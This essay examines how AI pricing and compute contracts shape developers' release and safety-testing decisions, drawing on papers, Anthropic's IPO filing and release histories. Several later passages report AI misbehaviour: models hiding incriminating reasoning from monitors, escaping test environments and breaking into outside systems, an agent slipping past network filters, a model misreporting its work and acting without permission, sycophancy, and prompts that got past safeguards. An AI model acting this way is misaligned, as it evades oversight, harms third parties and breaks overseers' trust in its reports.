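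A buyer of AI can count tokens, seats and resolved conversations, but can't easily tell how hard the developer looked for misaligned behaviour. By this reasoning, a flat fee has an advantage over metering because it doesn't reward the developer for increasing use at the expense of everything else. But a fixed wage works only if the worker would do both tasks reasonably well without extra pay. A developer on a flat fee saves money by giving customers less computing power, and the fee gives it no incentive to spend the savings on tests. The theory is also about an employer who sets the terms, whereas frontier developers mostly set their own prices.

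Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the work that isn't. The employer can then pay the first by results without distorting the second person's work. Outside evaluators who hold no equity in the developer fit this advice, because an early release earns them nothing.

Metering has its own measurement problem, because the seller counts the tokens and the customer sees only the text. The same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider whose model wrote "Damascus" as two tokens could claim that it had used four and charge twice as much. Requiring providers to disclose each token's probability would expose clumsy cheating. The paper proves that finding the highest believable count is computationally hard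 in general, but a simple shortcut still let a provider overcharge without arousing suspicion.

The researchers tested the shortcut on 600 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, using small open models set to give unusually varied answers. With one Llama model, the overcharge reached 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how many unlikely tokens the sampling settings allowed. They propose charging by the character, which would remove the reward for splitting words. But the provider's profit would then vary between answers, because its costs would still depend on tokens.

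An honest third party could also catch the cheating. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents an audit method that identified a dishonest provider from fewer than about 70 answers, while keeping the chance of wrongly accusing an honest one below 5%. The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities, which frontier developers may not want to share.

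Both papers are about billing honesty and have no bearing on when a developer releases a model. They show that a provider could overcharge, but give no evidence that any provider does. At $10 million a day in sales, a 1.8% overcharge would bring in $180,000 a day, far less than the $7 million a day at stake in the release decision.

*Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (Zhong, 2026) examines which payment terms make the most money when customers differ in how urgently they need an answer. In its model, the provider earns the most by giving every customer the same undegraded service and selling different amounts of access for flat fees, with a lower price per unit for larger amounts. This resembles subscriptions that offer one AI model with several usage limits.

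Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin instead sort customers by how much they value their tasks. According to Zhong, the most profitable menu in their model consists of committed-spend contracts and two-part tariffs, in which the customer pays a fixed fee plus a charge for use, as with Claude Enterprise. In *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026) model a provider that chooses a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and a customer who can keep the default, change it or leave. They found that the default affects the amount of reasoning only if customers value not having to choose.

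These theories help explain why one developer offers so many kinds of contract at once. But they describe how to sell a service that already exists, so they don't cover whether the seller should have tested it for longer.

### Racing for a prize

Laboratory experiments can show whether people take the risks that theory predicts. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 who played in pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

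Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but they put the winner at risk of a "setback" that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no risk of a setback, and a winner's setback didn't harm anyone else.

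Expected payoffs from Unsafe differed much more between the groups than how often participants chose it. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% of the time in those groups, respectively.

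Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no significant difference between them. They added the 10% group later. Its members took more risks than the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect that was only just statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

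The participants barely responded to a large increase in their own potential loss. This result fits poorly with the cost-of-delay formula, which predicts that a developer will be more careful when it has more to lose. Liability may still affect real developers, since a company with lawyers and a board has more time to calculate than someone playing online for £2.

Participants seemed to respond more to their opponents. In one analysis, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Reciprocity is a plausible explanation, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned comparisons had failed. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was much weaker and just missed statistical significance.

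The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Being a step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only if both players had just chosen Safe, and only in some versions of the analysis. Being ahead slightly raised the odds for a participant who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The experiment doesn't establish that fear of falling behind affects real developers, though it may well do so.

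Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the human participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Human players also varied much more than copies of any one model. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns. Humans used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

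It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When tested on the rules, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the game was the same. If a company used language models to simulate its rivals, the results would mostly reflect which model it chose.

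Neither experiment varied how customers pay. Every race had the same prize for the winner and the same payments per round. A useful follow-up would move money from the final prize into the per-round payments while keeping the expected total the same. If participants then took fewer risks, that would suggest steady income, like that from metered sales, creates less pressure than one large contract.

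### Releasing to some customers first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option to releasing a model to everyone or holding it back, which is to give it first only to people who defend computer systems. The paper considers models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities, an ability that helps both attackers and defenders.

In their model, the developer chooses how many weeks to keep the new AI model from attackers. Defenders get it immediately. They then have to find a vulnerability and write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over about nine weeks. Attackers only need to find the vulnerability and write a working exploit. Once a patch has shipped, they can also study it to find the vulnerability. A better AI model makes each step more likely to succeed in a given week.

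Giving attackers and defenders the same better model hardly helps the defenders, because attackers also finish sooner and users don't install patches any faster. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers' measure of attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defenders' losses barely changed. Giving defenders a head start reduced both attacks and losses.

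The developer wants to limit the defenders' losses but loses a fixed amount for each week it withholds the model from the public. For the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic did limit at first, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks with two vulnerabilities and about 12 weeks with one. The researchers also randomly varied their estimates of the models' abilities, 150 times for each of four model upgrades. A limited release was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

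Giving defenders some head start seems better supported than any particular number of weeks. The estimates of what each model can do came from GPT-5.1, which played five personas and used benchmark results to estimate how likely each step was to succeed. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and found that the best head start became shorter as the cost rose.

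The paper doesn't model payment structures or rival developers, but payment terms could enter through the cost of delay. It sets that cost at 0.05 a week, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on one completely unpatched vulnerability. In the metered example, a week's delay costs $49 million, which equals 0.05 if the damage would be $980 million a week. In the flat-fee example, a week's delay costs $10 million, which equals 0.05 if the damage would be $200 million a week. If a vulnerability would cause $200 million of damage a week, the flat-fee developer should give defenders the full head start, while the metered developer would choose a shorter one or none.

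The economic model probably overstates how long a developer would withhold an AI model, because it assumes the developer treats all of the defenders' losses as its own. A real company that would pay for only part of the damage would withhold the AI model for less time. The economic model also assumes that the developer bears the full cost of delay during a limited release, which is too high if defenders are paying customers. If they accounted for a fifth of the expected use in the metered example, the cost of keeping the AI model from everyone else would fall from $7 million a day to $5.6 million.

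That income could make it easier for a developer to finish testing before general release. But the model assumes that the new system's abilities are known from the start and that the system has already met the developer's standard for deployment. When a developer is still testing, it doesn't yet know those abilities, and fees from early customers would reward it for giving them access before the tests are finished.

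## What developers' accounts show

Anthropic gets about four-fifths of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use, but it has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. It disclosed this in its IPO prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, and in an amendment a week later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) called the filing the clearest view yet of how developers pay for frontier models.

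### Where the revenue comes from

In 2025 Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Usage therefore made up about 83% of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026 it made up 79%, or $26.3 billion, while subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The share from usage fell slightly even though Anthropic began moving its enterprise customers from flat fees to paying by the token in April. Individual subscribers may explain the fall, because the totals combine their payments with those of businesses.

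Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in those nine months, and none accounted for more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. If the five largest had halved their use for one month in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost roughly $700 million in sales.

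Government agencies account for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The company's move from $1 offers to discounted tokens mattered to the agencies, but the sums are too small to have much effect on when the company releases a model.

### A computing bill that doesn't follow sales

Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its spending on this capacity "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). This helped the company while demand surged, and revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

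A shortfall in sales can sharply increase Anthropic's losses if its costs don't fall too. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting first-half spending leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, or about $1.72 for each dollar spent on computing and infrastructure. If usage revenue had been 10% lower and costs had stayed the same, Anthropic's operating loss would have more than tripled, from $567 million to about $1.9 billion.

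About half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than long-term capacity but which Anthropic can let lapse sooner. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the quarter's loss mainly on $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme.

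The long-term contracts are much larger. Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of this is in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76%, is not subject to termination rights or unmet conditions.

The terms vary widely between suppliers. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum sums regardless of use and can end those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. Nscale, a smaller cloud company, can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

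Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $54.6 billion to more than $1 trillion, partly because the company kept signing contracts during 2026. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) distinguishes three figures in the November amendment: a table of obligations, a larger total, and an estimate that is not part of either. Reuters based its estimate on an earlier confidential draft, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that estimate as interchangeable with later ones.

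| Published figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | Hosting and computing that Anthropic could not cancel at the end of 2025 | Reuters |
| $320 billion | The table of obligations in the November amendment, nearly all purchase commitments | National Law Review |
| $417 billion | Long-term commitments by early 2026 | Reuters |
| $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use | IBTimes UK |
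| Up to $807 billion | A press tally of contracts in the October filing, which mixes minimums, maximums and estimates | Muppidi and Hirsch |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, including leases that have not started and deals signed after 30 September | EconoTimes |
| $1.05 to $1.07 trillion | The same total plus estimated payments under contracts with no fixed dollar amount | National Law Review |

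The sums due soon matter more for release decisions than any of these totals. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. A year of sales at the third-quarter rate would bring in slightly less, $67.8 billion, and the company also has to pay its staff.

### New models and new revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times the figure for a year earlier, and the company attributed the growth to model and product releases that expanded usage. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. At first sight, this suggests that a late release would cause severe financial damage.

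But the 80% includes customers who would have bought an older Claude model if the new one hadn't existed. Anthropic might have lost some of them to rivals and kept most of the others. Measuring how much a release adds would require comparing total sales with what they would have been without it, which neither Anthropic nor outsiders can observe.

New models can also reduce revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new versions, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because greater use far outweighed the lower prices. If rivals had not been cutting prices, Anthropic could have kept its old prices for longer.

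Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz links the slowdown to the poor reception of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, releasing a model on time does little for sales when customers prefer a competitor's. He also mentions claims that consumption drops seasonally in the third quarter, which would make the slowdown weaker evidence for this.

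Anthropic also says that staying at the frontier inherently involves overlapping releases, so it may never recover sales lost during a delay. For a model that earns most of its money in its first six months, a two-week delay is about 8% of that period. The loss is smaller if testing one model also delays the next, because the first then stays on sale longer.

### What the risk warnings prove

Anthropic also warned investors that, now that AI contributes to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a related warning that some capabilities may be discovered only after deployment, when withdrawing or retraining a model would be expensive.

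Companies list risks partly to protect themselves, because investors who lose money have a weaker complaint if the prospectus warned them. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list is still long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

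Anthropic considered the possibility that its evaluations might fall behind important enough to disclose, but its warnings don't show how likely this is or that the company has released a model with tests unfinished. Anthropic also attributes the problem to the speed of AI-assisted research, not to customer contracts, so it could have given the same warning if every customer paid a flat fee.

In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It based this on internal estimates and expectations for future models. This passage is harder to dismiss as routine, because a specific statement about the near future, added within a week, gives investors more information than a general warning that technology moves fast.

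Anthropic also acknowledged that, because of its safety measures, it might improve its models more slowly than rivals that accept fewer limits. It disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. If he is right, investors may have received a weaker account of Anthropic's readiness to delay than its own staff would give.

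### Reasons a delay might cost less

Anthropic can afford to wait. At the end of September it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, enough to cover the next year's computing commitments nearly twice over without selling anything. It then raised $81.3 billion in its share offering and $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

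Third-quarter revenue averaged $184 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, a 14-day delay would postpone or lose about $258 million in sales, or 0.2% of the company's September cash and investments. The company can therefore pay its bills without releasing a model early, but it still has a financial reason to avoid the delay.

A fall in the share price could make the loss much larger. If news of a delay cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, shareholders would lose $10 billion, nearly 40 times the sales at stake. Legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure may distort decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and its employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. A developer's caution might instead reassure investors, and no delay since the listing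 has shown which reaction is more likely.

Scarce computing power is a better reason to think that a developer loses little revenue by delaying a new model. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available capacity, so a new model would mostly displace sales of older ones.

Such a switch can add little revenue, as with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said in September that the model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving the company's margins. If margins were the same, Anthropic's cost of serving each task must also have fallen by about 40%. The same chips could then handle about 67% more tasks at 60% of the old price, bringing in the same revenue. As long as customers were queuing for Opus 5, Anthropic would have lost little immediate revenue by testing Opus 5.5 for another two weeks.

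The argument fails once customers have a better alternative. At Vercel, which routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent there, so it was losing volume faster than revenue. The shortage may also end. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic has warned that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it.

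Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell to businesses, so it has more to lose from a serious failure. The accounts don't show how many customers chose Claude because they considered it safer. Anthropic warned that an accident involving any developer's frontier model could damage the whole industry. It has less to gain from being careful if a rival's accident would hurt it anyway.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its social mission. They can therefore legally accept lower profits to allow more testing, though that duty doesn't specify how long to test. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. But all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold a model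 back for a couple of months, founders and employees could ally against the trustees.

The founders' control of the company could also let them delay a release. According to Mowshowitz, their single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't force them to hurry. The seven founders, who believe AI could be catastrophic and have a great deal of money in the company, would then decide whether a model stays in testing. Public-benefit status allows a long delay, but it is weak evidence that one would happen.

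### Fixed bills or customer contracts

At full delivery, the SpaceXAI contract costs Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, or about $1.4 billion over two weeks. Anthropic would owe that amount whether it released a model at once or delayed it by two weeks, so the bill doesn't, by itself, make an earlier release more profitable.

Fixed chip bills slightly raise the cost of delay, because the developer can't save money on chips it leaves idle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, leaving 85 cents for everything else. If it could hand back idle chips, postponing a dollar of sales would cost it 85 cents. If it has to pay for the chips anyway and has no other use for them, it loses the whole dollar, about 18% more. By comparison, metered pricing in the earlier hypothetical example made a delay almost five times as expensive as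 flat fees did.

Even 18% is probably too high, because Anthropic would soon find other uses for chips that a delay left idle. It used no more than 27% of its computing to serve customers in that half-year, and most of the rest went to research, training and internal use. By April, its staff's monthly use of Claude would have cost more at list prices than their monthly pay, excluding shares, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026).

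Over several years, the fixed bills matter more. Anthropic has committed to spend about $447.5 billion through the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. To recoup that, it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It could easily survive one late model, but if it regularly tested for two months longer than its rivals and lost customers each time, it might not grow fast enough to pay for capacity it has already ordered. This pressure to release early would remain even if all its customers moved to flat fees.

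Customer contracts thus probably have more influence on the date of a particular release, while computing commitments limit how often a developer can delay releases. Managers may not separate the two so clearly, and one who sees a $3.1 billion invoice every month may want a new product on sale even if calculations show that the invoice is irrelevant to the release date.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

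OpenAI has relied more on flat fees than Anthropic has. It told Bloomberg in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. It also made larger commitments relative to its revenue. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put them at $1.4 trillion, about 70 times the $20 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI expected by the end of the year. Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion are about 13 times its annualised revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

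On these figures, Anthropic should be in more of a hurry to deploy if customer contracts are the main influence on timing, and OpenAI should be if computing bills are. But the two companies' figures are nearly a year apart, and OpenAI has since moved some customers to paying by the token. OpenAI hasn't yet published comparable accounts because it has put off its own share offering until 2027.

OpenAI reacted urgently to competition even though it charged flat fees. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT faster. Monthly subscribers can leave within weeks, so much of OpenAI's flat-fee revenue was less secure than it would have been under annual contracts.

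Google and Microsoft can pay for computing out of other businesses, whereas substantially all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools. Google still planned in June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so advertising doesn't cover everything it wants to build. Google also earns money from Anthropic, a competitor that has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. In 2025, Amazon and Google together kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales made through their platforms. If Google holds back a Gemini model for more testing and a customer buys Claude through Google's cloud instead, Google loses only part of the sale.

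## What the record of releases and delays shows

OpenAI staff have accused the company of rushing safety tests, but it has also shelved a nearly finished model because the model did badly on safety tests. In both cases, subscribers paid flat fees and businesses paid by the token. The payment structure alone can't explain such different decisions, but it could have influenced some of them.

### Complaints about rushed testing in 2024 and 2025

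OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Free users got GPT-4o with tight usage limits, subscribers got higher limits for their flat fee, and businesses paid by the token.

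Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI's testing time had shrunk from months to days. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week, while GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, but one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

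In the same month, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with nearly anything they told it. Days before OpenAI withdrew the update, an employee boasted online that the company had never shipped one for that model so quickly.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report weeks later, in April. Obsolete found the report light on details. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model, so the late report does not necessarily mean that testing was late. Customers could use the model free or through a subscription at first, and Google began charging by the token before the report came out.

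The complaint about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was that Anthropic had broken a promise. In 2023 the company had committed to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels before it reached the third. Opus 4 was its first model to get the third level's protections, because Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had not fully defined the fourth level by then. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth. Anthropic had dropped the more detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. Nobody showed that it had skipped a test its current policy required, and it applied the stricter protections before it was sure the model needed them.

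Some of this would be harder to repeat. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a large developer that publishes its safety report weeks after releasing a new model now risks breaking the law. OpenAI also requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 but published a system card, its account of safety tests, only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan, 2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks and had apparently had no safety evaluation. An edit to the post adds that the Pro models have lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. The likely defence is that a Pro model is the same underlying model with extra software that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best.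 Tests of the ordinary version would then cover much of the risk, though perhaps not what the model can do with the extra effort. OpenAI charged 12 times as much per token for GPT-5.4 Pro as for GPT-5.4, which made delaying the release more expensive if many customers wanted it, but OpenAI was already releasing Pro models without their own cards before it set that price.

### Models that developers held back

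In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and run. Sam Altman said the company needed more safety tests because it could never take the model back after release, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. OpenAI would have earned no usage fees from the model, so the delay fits the theory that developers wait more readily when they lose little revenue by waiting. It fits Altman's explanation equally well, since a developer can switch off a faulty model on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies.

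Anthropic more clearly gave up revenue with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that Anthropic offered the model only to approved organisations because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Landolt and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found it was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

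Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At first, Anthropic bore most of the cost of their use and had little to gain by rushing to add more partners. Once the credits ran out, it would earn two and a half times as much per token as it later charged for Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards. It released Fable 5 about two months after the preview.

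Anthropic may have found it fairly cheap to restrict Mythos Preview, because it was already short of chips for the models on sale.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft, The Indian Express (2026) reports from the company's prospectus. It accepted the delay even though it earns most of its revenue from usage. But the delay came before training, when no customer was expecting the model on a particular date, and its purpose was to prevent theft rather than to finish an evaluation. Separately, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models got into real outside systems during exercises that lasted 10 to 34 hours.

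### OpenAI's pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first delay in 2026 affected its own staff. In July it paused their access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The same month, its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

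On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. The largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI said the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued.

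OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it determined that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes extensive tests, including a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also evaluated Astra's alignment.

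OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. By OpenAI's own standard, the required testing was complete on 3 September, but the company released the model while it was still investigating these results. On 22 September it revised some health scores in the card because it had set up the tests wrongly, and noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations.

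OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and said that subscribers, business customers, API users and Amazon's cloud would get it "over the coming days". Customers who pay a flat fee therefore had to wait about as long as those who pay by the token.

A second pause began after 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case (its written argument that the training was safe) that this couldn't happen. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using tools with them, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, and decided never to resume training the model involved. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the repaired system and found more flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits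 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI kept launching products in those 11 days. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week the pause began, and on 29 September it launched "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A training pause delays a developer's future models but lets it keep selling finished ones. It may even slow safety work for a while, since this pause also stopped evaluations.

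### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision separate from the pause then under way. The model had been days or weeks from launch, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it started tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models and cheaper services as it competes with Anthropic, was scheduled for 29 September.

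OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a release after bad test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so the decision affected products that brought in a lot of money. But OpenAI still had new models to sell, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and Sol and Luna for about a week. OpenAI also planned to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base for later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), so it didn't waste everything it had spent on training.

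Safety is also hard to separate from quality. A company that pays an agent by the token to fix its software doesn't want one that lies about the repair, so OpenAI might have shelved the same model to avoid annoying its customers.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In June, a government had already made such a decision for Anthropic.

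### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received an order from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

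*US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* (ICTbusiness) reports that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had spoken to US officials. Amazon earns a share of the Claude sales it handles, so it stood to lose some money from the suspension order. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and could draw similar abilities out of rival models such as GPT-5.5. The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments," according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

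The government lifted the controls on 30 June, four days after some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026), and had agreed to work more closely with the government on testing before release. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft a little later.

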